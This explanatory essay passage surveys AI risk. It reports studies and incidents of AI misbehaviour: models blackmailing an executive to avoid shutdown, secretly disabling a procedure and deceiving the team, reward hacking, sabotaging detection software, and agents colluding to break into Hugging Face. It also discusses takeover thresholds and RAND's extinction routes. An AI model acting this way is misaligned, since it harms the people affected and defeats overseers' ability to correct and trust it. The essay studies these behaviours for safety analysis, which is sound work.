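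Even if all four premises held, the machine would still have to decide what to do. It could publish its findings and leave the decision to people, or it could make everyone infertile without asking. Making everyone infertile would kill nobody, so a rule against killing would not prevent it. Metzinger predicts that people would immediately declare war on such a machine. Since a war would cause great suffering, the machine would have a reason to hide its verdict until it could act without provoking one. Metzinger thinks a fully rational superintelligence would have no trouble ending its own existence, but it might still resist being switched off before it had finished.

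The scenario is not really misanthropic by Kidd's definition, because the machine objects to the suffering in people's lives rather than to their moral character, and its verdict covers animals too. Metzinger does have it suggest that people can never be genuinely altruistic or truly rational, but it says this to explain why they would reject the verdict, not why they should not exist. A misanthropic machine could change its mind if people behaved better, whereas Metzinger's would need their lives to improve. He sketches one such outcome, in which AI alters human brains so that life becomes worth living, though wild animals would still suffer.

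### For the sake of other life, or of machines

Some people want humanity gone because of the damage it does to the rest of nature. Kidd reports that some members of the Voluntary Human Extinction movement welcome the prospect of humanity's destruction. Cooper (2021), in *Humankind, Animals and Misanthropy*, argues that humans compare badly with animals morally, but he does not conclude that humanity should be eliminated. Benatar also distances himself from ecofascists, who share some of his beliefs about the environment. In The Ethics Centre's *Anti-natalism*, he compares this overlap to the Nazis' opposition to smoking, which is no reason to start smoking.

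A machine that judged humanity better gone because people slaughter 63 billion animals a year could take the less drastic step of developing a substitute for meat. The ecological verdict also conflicts with Metzinger's. If most wild animals live bad lives, a planet returned to nature would still be full of misery, and without people there may be nobody left to relieve it.

Others think people should give way to something better. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price about people with this view. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, the Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a party in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, thinks AI's purpose should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. Richard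 Sutton, a leading AI researcher, compares making AI to having children, and says it would be all right for people to go if they were really holding the universe back. Landymore's title goes further than these remarks, none of which expresses a hope that machines will kill anyone. People might also give way gradually, without an attack.

The case for machine successors assumes that minds matter for what they can experience and achieve, whatever they are made of. One can accept this and still oppose replacing people. Parents expect their children to outlive them, but no child's talents would justify killing the parents. The successors would also have to be worthy. Bostrom has imagined a technologically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious, and it is hard to see what would be gained by leaving the universe to such a society. Landymore objects that the advocates treat people as expendable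 while giving them a cosmic purpose as a stepping stone to machines.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (*Canadian Journal of Bioethics*, 2025), Torres asks whether extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence would be bad, and distinguishes three positions. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as the way it happens is bad. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what is lost afterwards, such as future happiness or unfinished human projects. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

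People who hold these positions would judge the cases above differently. Someone with an equivalence view could accept a voluntary, painless end to childbearing but would condemn a massacre. Someone with a further-loss view would regret both, though perhaps less if conscious machines carried on what people valued. A pro-extinctionist would welcome human extinction but could still think it wrong to cause it by force.

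### Aligned with whom

In Metzinger's scenario, the machine is aligned, and people still end up at war with it. One could define "aligned" to exclude any machine that would end humanity against people's will. Aligned machines would then be safe by definition, but nobody could know that a machine was aligned without knowing what it would eventually conclude.

The problem comes partly from ambiguity about which human wishes the machine should follow. A machine that followed people's present wishes would not act on Metzinger's verdict, because almost everyone wants humanity to continue, but one that followed the wishes people would have after better reflection might. Gloor asks whether people would permit such an outcome in their instructions or veto it in advance. A veto is safer, but it can also protect moral errors. Slave-owners, for example, could have used one to keep their machine from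 ever questioning slavery.

One compromise would be to let the machine argue for its conclusion but not act without consent. Gloor suggests that people might accept even an unwelcome verdict if the machine could persuade them by honest argument. But people would struggle to tell honest argument from manipulation by a far better reasoner, and a majority could hardly consent to extinction on behalf of everyone else. Gloor favours a cooperative project that seeks a compromise between different people's values, keeps suffering comparatively low and guards against catastrophic failure. He thinks the need for broad support would most probably rule out universal anti-natalism.

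The case for machine successors raises a simpler problem, which doesn't depend on superhuman moral insight. A developer who wanted machines to replace people could build one that shared this aim, and it would be perfectly aligned with its maker. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, gave the *Wall Street Journal* an insider's impression that few people in AI think humanity should get out of the way, but that those few hold very influential positions.

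## What present AI systems show about hostile motives

A language model will write a speech like that of Radius, the robot in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, about becoming master over people for anyone who asks, so the speech is not evidence that the model wants to master anyone. Evidence about motives has to come from what systems do, how their behaviour changes when researchers change the situation, and, to a limited extent, what goes on inside them.

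### Playing a part

The best-known account of hostile talk is *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Developers can turn a language model into a chatbot by starting a text with a description of a helpful assistant talking to a user, and the model then supplies the assistant's lines. The paper compares this to improvised acting, except that the model has not settled on a single character. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model has not committed to an object even when it says it has thought of one, so if the user goes back and asks for the answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

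On this reading, a chatbot that says it fears shutdown is producing what a character in its position would be likely to say, and fiction has many such characters. Shanahan and colleagues think the behaviour can still be dangerous, because a model that can send emails or spend money may do as much damage by playing a machine that fights for its survival as it would if it really were one.

The remedy depends on whether a system is playing a hostile role or has a hostile final goal. New instructions can change the role, but a system with a hostile final goal would keep pursuing it, perhaps less openly. One sign of such a goal would be that it persists when the wording and setting change. Another would be that the system is willing to give up something else to achieve it, which a model doesn't have to do to write a threatening sentence.

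### Hostility that spreads from a narrow lesson

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after training on a narrow flawed task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 while fine-tuning models, which means training finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the training examples showed an assistant supplying code with security holes. The models learned to write such code, but they also began to give toxic answers to general questions. Some answers called for AI to subjugate humans, although the examples contained nothing about this. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with openly available weights.

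Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code with an educational purpose. The second control is more informative because those models also learned to write insecure code, but their examples implied an assistant who was teaching rather than one who was maliciously slipping security holes into a stranger's program. The models that changed seem to have learned the malicious character implied by their examples as well as the code.

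In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that character inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the features before and after the bad fine-tuning and found several that corresponded to misaligned personas. Strengthening the most influential one, which they called the toxic persona, made an ordinary model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also restored normal behaviour.

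This suggests that what happens inside the model roughly fits the role-play reading. The original model could already represent a villain, and the fine-tuning made it more likely to play one. A deeply held wish to subjugate humanity ought to be harder to remove than this behavior was. But the easy repair is only partly reassuring, because the damage was also easy to do.

Nobody would deliberately train a commercial model on sabotaged code, but MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that the effect can also arise from reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task by a trick, for example by making the program that checks the work report a success. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, first taught a model about such tricks through extra documents or instructions. They then trained it on tasks where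 the tricks worked, using some of the coding tasks on which Anthropic trains its Claude models.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent.

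When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This matches the result of Betley's educational control. In both experiments, the spread of misbehaviour depended on what the flawed behaviour implied about the model.

The sabotage is stronger evidence of hostility than the talk of subjugation, because the model acted against the people using it. But it doesn't establish spite, since a model that cheated and pursued only high scores would also have reason to weaken software that detects cheating. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a more modest reading of the original effect, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. If so, the hostile answers would show what that training had suppressed rather than a new motive.

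### Whether stories of evil AI come true

If models imitate characters from their training text, then fiction by Čapek and Cameron, and researchers' writing about paperclip maximisers, may all contribute to hostile behaviour. According to the Jerusalem Post, Anthropic argues that AIs in science fiction often rebel when someone tries to deactivate them, and that real systems trained on such stories may repeat the pattern under pressure.

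Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea directly. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each and varied only the material about AI in the pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text with most discussion of AI removed, including references to villains such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced dangerous situations and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). These documents included research papers, news reports, science fiction and film summaries.

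Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

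| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of bad AI had much less effect than the stories of good AI, raising misaligned choices by six percentage points in the familiar scenarios and not at all in the others. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the misaligned one half the time, so the 45% and 51% in the first and third rows are close to chance. The third row is therefore poor evidence that stories of bad AI gave the model a preference for misaligned choices. The second row is better evidence that existing text about AI does some harm, since removing it lowered the rate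 by 14 and 18 points.

The documents about well-behaved AI often describe a system that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, so a model trained on them learns how to act in such situations. A model trained on no text about AI doesn't learn this, which may be why adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones.

Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same further training, as companies do before release. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about good AI. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to identify and correct in later training. However, when they added the stories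 of bad AI only towards the end of pretraining, the harm could persist after the later training.

The experiment measures what a small model predicts an AI assistant would do in a single choice between two written options, not what an agent does over hours of work. The misaligned options also appeal to self-preservation, resources and avoiding shutdown, so the scores concern conflict over means and have little bearing on spite.

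Tice and colleagues also tested whether positive stories about AI could protect a model against emergent misalignment, and found that they could not. This may be because the villain in emergent misalignment need not be a machine. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic persona responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and literature has many human ones. If this explanation is right, a model trained only on positive stories about AI could still learn villainous behavior from human characters such as Iago. It is a guess, but it fits both results.

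Stories of evil AI therefore probably contribute something to misaligned behaviour, but adding more of them has a small measured effect, and the shortage of examples of AI behaving well seems to matter more. This evidence does not support suppressing stories of evil AI. Adding stories in which AI behaves well is more effective, and it lowered these models' average scores on tests of general ability by only two to four points.

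### The blackmail experiments

In 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which models from several companies worked as agents with access to a fictional firm's email. In the best-known one, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the model down. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a later account of how the company tried to correct the behaviour.

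The model had no use for the executive's embarrassment except as leverage. This is the conflict over means that Bostrom predicted, and nobody had told the systems to value survival for its own sake. The simulation also made blackmail unusually likely, because it put the model under threat, gave it compromising information and left it few good alternatives.

Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. This counts against the idea that models were just performing for testers, since they should then have misbehaved more when they thought they were being tested. It doesn't refute the role-play reading, in which a sceptic might say the models recognised a familiar plot and supplied the expected ending, because a character in a story also believes that its situation is real.

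Anthropic later considered two explanations for the blackmail. Training after pretraining might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have come from pretraining and survived because later training failed to discourage it. *Teaching Claude why* attributes the behaviour largely to pretraining. At the time, almost all of the company's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, and what the model learned from them did not carry over to its work as an agent.

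Several attempts to change the behaviour also shed light on what was driving it:

- Training on examples in which the model resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.
- Rewriting those examples so that the model also reasoned about its values and ethics reduced it to 3%.
- Training on advice to people facing ethical dilemmas did equally well with far less data, although the model itself was never the one in the dilemma.
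- Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories of admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in another experiment.

The last result agrees with Tice and colleagues' findings, but the training used the documents and stories together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The second and third results suggest that the models lacked a general habit of weighing ethical reasons when they acted, and that training could supply one. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in this test, but warns that a good score may not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but misbehaved in unfamiliar ones much more often than later models did. Anthropic also acknowledges that its checks cannot rule out catastrophic action in some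 other situation.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a different motive. In the simulation, the model is the chief research agent on a project that will remove another AI model's ability to report on itself. The files show that the agent has objected on welfare grounds, and that the project leader has overruled it and restricted its right to post. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the procedure in 11 of 20 runs and let the team believe it had worked. It intervened openly in eight more. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly, in one of 20 runs, but most openly overrode the team in some runs.

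If the agent's stated reasons were its real ones, it deceived people to protect another AI and gained nothing itself. But the scenario had already assigned it the objection, so Gemini may have been continuing to play a character it found in the files. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they warn against using the rates to rank models.

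Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case in which a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him. They describe the attack as coercion, intended to pressure him into accepting the code, though a vengeful agent might well have done the same. One way to tell the two motives apart would have been to accept the code and see whether the attacks continued.

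### What investigators found in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. By mistake, the test included many tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two of the three investigators work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

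The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to deceive the program that would score them, and hoped to find information about it in Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
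|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and to find solutions or records for about 30. The attack was unnecessary even for these purposes. The agents believed that the scorer would read a record of their work and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

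Many agents acknowledged that the intrusion lay outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. However, one agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences, which the agent that proposed it then dropped. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried.

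Some behaviour also fits poorly with a simple drive to survive. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks or end their runs, so that others could learn from the result. Several of them had little time left or believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, also raise the possibility that the agents treated the whole group as themselves, in which case the sacrifice was not altruistic.

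None of the label categories covers ill will towards people. The AI systems that did the labelling derived the categories from the agents' reasoning, so they would probably have created one for hatred if it had been common and openly expressed. They might not have done so for rare or unspoken hostility. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They found no specific case in which it lied to them, but cannot rule this out.

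Anthropic has since investigated its own models in a similar way. In four incidents during hacking exercises, Claude models gained access to real outside systems. Their instructions said they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. Anthropic first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

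To test the explanation, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the middle of the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. As evidence to the contrary became clearer, it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when given hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

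Neither result looks like malice. A system that wanted to hurt the company would have no reason to care about authorisation, and learning that people were real wouldn't stop a system that wanted to hurt people in general. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and it found no goals beyond the assigned task. A company investigating its own product has an interest in that conclusion, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

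### Which motives have turned up

Conflict over means is the best-documented motive. It appears in the blackmail simulations and, if Lynch and colleagues read the case correctly, in MJ Rathbun's attack on a real person. Cassel and colleagues also cite a case between machines, a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025) in which resources were scarce and agents could attack one another. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while Claude models prioritized sharing.

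The incidents of 2026 come closer to indifference than to hostility, although "indifference" is slightly too strong, because some of the agents hesitated or held back. They gave outsiders' interests a little weight, but nearly always put completing the task first. This may be no different from indifference for the people affected, but it gives anyone trying to correct the behaviour some existing concern to build on.

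AI systems have so far only imitated moral judgements against humanity. ChaosGPT tweeted one after a user ordered it to destroy humanity, and models with emergent misalignment produce similar statements without such an order. Gemini's sabotage rested on an apparent moral objection to a particular experiment, not to humanity.

AI systems have also expressed spite in words, but no experiment or investigation described here has found it as a final goal. This is limited evidence that such a goal is absent, because hardly any of this research looked for it. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned agents, sorts their behaviour by perceived threat, perceived opportunity and reasoning, a scheme adapted from a theory of why people commit fraud. It suits agents under pressure better than agents that enjoy causing harm. Cassel and colleagues measured how often models show consideration for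 other AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38% of the time, and four rivals did so 27% to 32% of the time. The study did not measure consideration for people, and a model that withholds help does not necessarily wish harm.

In the blackmail simulations, harming the executive helped the model, so a spiteful model and a self-interested one would have made the same threat. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the models lost nothing by giving hostile answers. A better test for spite would let a model harm someone only by doing slightly worse at its own task, with nothing to gain from the harm. It would also vary the wording enough to show whether the model was only following a script. To detect vengefulness, the test would have to give the model a grievance first.

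## What a hostile machine would have to be able to do

ChaosGPT had about the worst order anyone could give a machine, and all it achieved was two tweets. Investigators found no sign of ill will in the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet those agents got into a real company's systems. Risk analysts therefore treat what a machine can do as a separate condition from what it wants:

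chance of catastrophe = chance that the machine could cause one × chance that it would if it could

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spiteful system is certain to attack but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the means to cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.01%. If an indifferent system has a 50% chance of having the means, and a 10% chance of using them in a way that ruins people if it does, the chance is 5%, which is 500 times as high.

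Strength can also affect motive. In the bargaining example, a machine that was more likely to win a war demanded more in return for peace. But evidence about what systems want is often of little use in judging what they can do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats as separate claims that AI systems will have advanced capabilities, that some misaligned systems will seek power, and that this will permanently disempower humanity. The blackmail simulations provide evidence about whether systems seek power, but almost none about whether a system that tried could disempower anyone.

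### How much power is enough

Bostrom's standard for a takeover is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". How much superiority that takes depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to be safe from attack as well. A machine that wiped out both humanity and itself would cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world.

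Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, therefore proposes a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which consists of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophic risk here is one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people.

A machine could do major damage without being better than people at everything. Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* concentrates on a few "crucial capabilities" that could be enough: biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How good a machine would have to be at any of these depends on the defences it faces. This focus on specific capabilities answers critics who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence is not a single quantity. Human-level intelligence is already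 enough for some catastrophes, since whoever is authorised to control a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. The chapter places the danger anywhere on the path from narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, to full superintelligence.

The machine might not need to escape. Its owners could release it for profit, out of ideology or desperation, or because they trusted it. It could even officially remain an adviser, if it had never been wrong and so nobody would risk their job by overruling it.

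Sotala also doubts that a machine would always wait for a decisive advantage before acting. Suppose a machine has a 5% chance of taking over now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 95% chance that a rival will act first and shut it out. Waiting gives it only a 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% chance, so it does better to act now, although it will almost certainly fail. Turchin and Denkenberger's young AI faces the same pressure to act early. A failed attack could still kill millions of people, and it could weaken institutions enough that the next dangerous system would meet less resistance.

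### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used a fault tree to show how the conditions for a takeover fit together. A fault tree is an engineering method that starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the method to the nuclear industry. Causes join at logic gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if every cause below it occurs, while the event above an OR gate happens if any one of them does. For example, a hospital loses power only if both the mains and the generator fail (an AND gate), and the generator fails if it breaks down or runs out of fuel (an OR gate).

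At the top of Barrett and Baum's tree is a global catastrophe. It needs both a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage and unsafe action by that superintelligence. Each of these in turn needs three conditions, so all six must hold:

| For the machine to gain the advantage | For its actions to be unsafe |
|---|---|
| AI that improves itself can become superintelligent | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
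| People create a "seed AI" able to begin the process | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters it |

The left-hand column covers capability and the right-hand column mostly motive. The tree has no separate branches for spite, indifference or a moral judgement against humanity, because any of them would make a superintelligence's actions unsafe. Preventing any one of the six conditions would prevent this kind of catastrophe, though deterrence may be unlikely to work. Bostrom argues that a machine with a decisive strategic advantage could not be deterred, because it would have nothing to fear from anyone.

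Lower down, OR gates mark points where any one of several events is enough. People could create a seed AI by designing one from scratch, copying a human brain in software or taking some other route. Attempts to make its goals safe could fail because of a wrong theory, a programmer's error or an adversary's interference, and any of these could happen before or during the machine's self-improvement.

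Choosing between an AND gate and an OR gate can be hard. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail or if the measures for confining a finished superintelligence fail, but in the next sentence they join the two conditions with "and". If each barrier independently had a 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails would be 75% with an OR gate and 25% with an AND gate. The AND gate makes more sense, because one working barrier should be enough.

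Elsewhere in their tree, Barrett and Baum label gates "AND/OR?" to show uncertainty. Nobody knows, for example, whether safe goals require precautions both before and during self-improvement, or whether one set would be enough. Suppose each set has an independent 30% chance of failing. If either set is enough, the attempt fails 9% of the time, and if both are necessary, it fails 51% of the time. An analyst who thought the two possibilities equally likely would average the two figures and get 30%. Barrett and Baum put no such probabilities in their tree because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

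The tree shows where a safety measure could act. Barrett and Baum suggest that enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with a machine that improved slowly, but not with one that improved too fast for anyone to intervene. The tree covers only machines that reach superintelligence by improving themselves, so it leaves out most of Sotala's scenarios. Adding more routes raises the total chance of catastrophe. If there were five independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happened would be about 23%.

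### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to put numbers on such an argument. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain by having power over people. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

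| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
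| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith would have raised it by a percentage point or two to cover scenarios that do not fit every premise. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not revise the figures for the individual premises. The numbers are his own judgements, and he calls them unstable. When he tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

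The first premise now looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2021. Raising it to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other five original figures gives 7.9%, so faster progress alone does not make catastrophe likely on his estimate.

The limits of machine power matter most in the fifth premise. Carlsmith thinks people would more likely than not regain control after a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The outcome would depend on how the machine's abilities compared with the defences of its time. Skill at hacking, for example, would help it little if security had improved just as much. It would benefit from money, computing power, automated factories and human workers, whom it could pay, deceive or threaten. But research needs laboratories and physical experiments, and a plant that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide.

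Carlsmith agrees with Bostrom that a machine could use violence without hating anyone, but it might equally gain most of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services. In an armed conflict, it could keep backup copies of itself, and people might not know where to retaliate. People would have the advantage of infrastructure suited to human beings.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. Ten premises at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. In a world where misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people would have ignored many warnings, so their chance of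 stopping the next disaster might be worse than it seems now. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong economic incentive.

Carlsmith accepts the last point and treats his product as a lower limit on the probability of this kind of catastrophe. He replies to the first that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he restated the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he already knew the six-step result and admits that he had become used to thinking in six steps. Comparing his figure with one from someone who had never seen it would be more useful.

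### Whether a machine could kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND Corporation study, examined how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change to kill every human being, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed and led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working through the three methods.

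Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease is a plausible means of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving only 5,000 survivors out of eight billion people would require killing about 99.99994%. Vermeer's team concluded that someone probably could design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

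**Climate change** caused by carbon dioxide would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But other greenhouse gases are far more powerful and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth too hot to live on. An AI would have to organise their production without international monitors stopping it.

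Vermeer concludes that exterminating humanity would be immensely difficult but not impossible. The team found four requirements, and thinks the attempt would fail if any one were missing:

- The AI adopts an objective of causing extinction.
- It gains control of the physical systems it needs, such as chemical factories.
- It persuades people to help, and hides what it is doing for long enough.
- It can keep going without people, because it would have to hunt down survivors after society collapsed.

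RAND's requirement that the machine have human extinction as an objective seems to contradict the argument from indifference, in which a machine destroys humanity without wishing to. Separating final goals from instrumental ones resolves part of the conflict. A paperclip maximiser that saw people as a threat could meet the requirement without hating them, because it could adopt their extinction as an instrumental goal and drop it if the threat went away.

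The remaining disagreement is real, but it depends on whether people are still in control. Vermeer says none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which is convincing while people are monitoring the air and closing illegal factories. A machine that had already taken control and did not need a habitable planet could release the same gases as a by-product of its industry. RAND examined ways of killing people who can still resist, while Bostrom's argument is mainly about a machine that people can no longer stop.

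The study weakens the case that a machine would cause human extinction as a means to another goal. If it wanted only to stop people interfering, it would have succeeded long before only a few thousand were left, and hunting survivors in remote places would use resources it could spend on its main goal. It might hunt them anyway if it thought they could one day rebuild, but it wouldn't have to kill everyone to have a decisive strategic advantage.

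The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to the study, an AI could still cause considerable devastation short of extinction if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. These measures would work against any attacker, human or machine, whatever its motive.

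### Whether people would have time to stop it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to how writers on AI risk infer power from intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can limit a machine's power even as its abilities grow. Companies usually try a system on less important work before trusting it with more, so if a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, the company would withdraw it long before letting it run a factory.

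This argument is a good reply to the story of a machine that takes its instructions too literally, but it is weaker against a machine that understands what people want and behaves well until it no longer has to, as Bostrom's pi-calculating machine does. A record of good conduct in small matters would help such a machine gain power.

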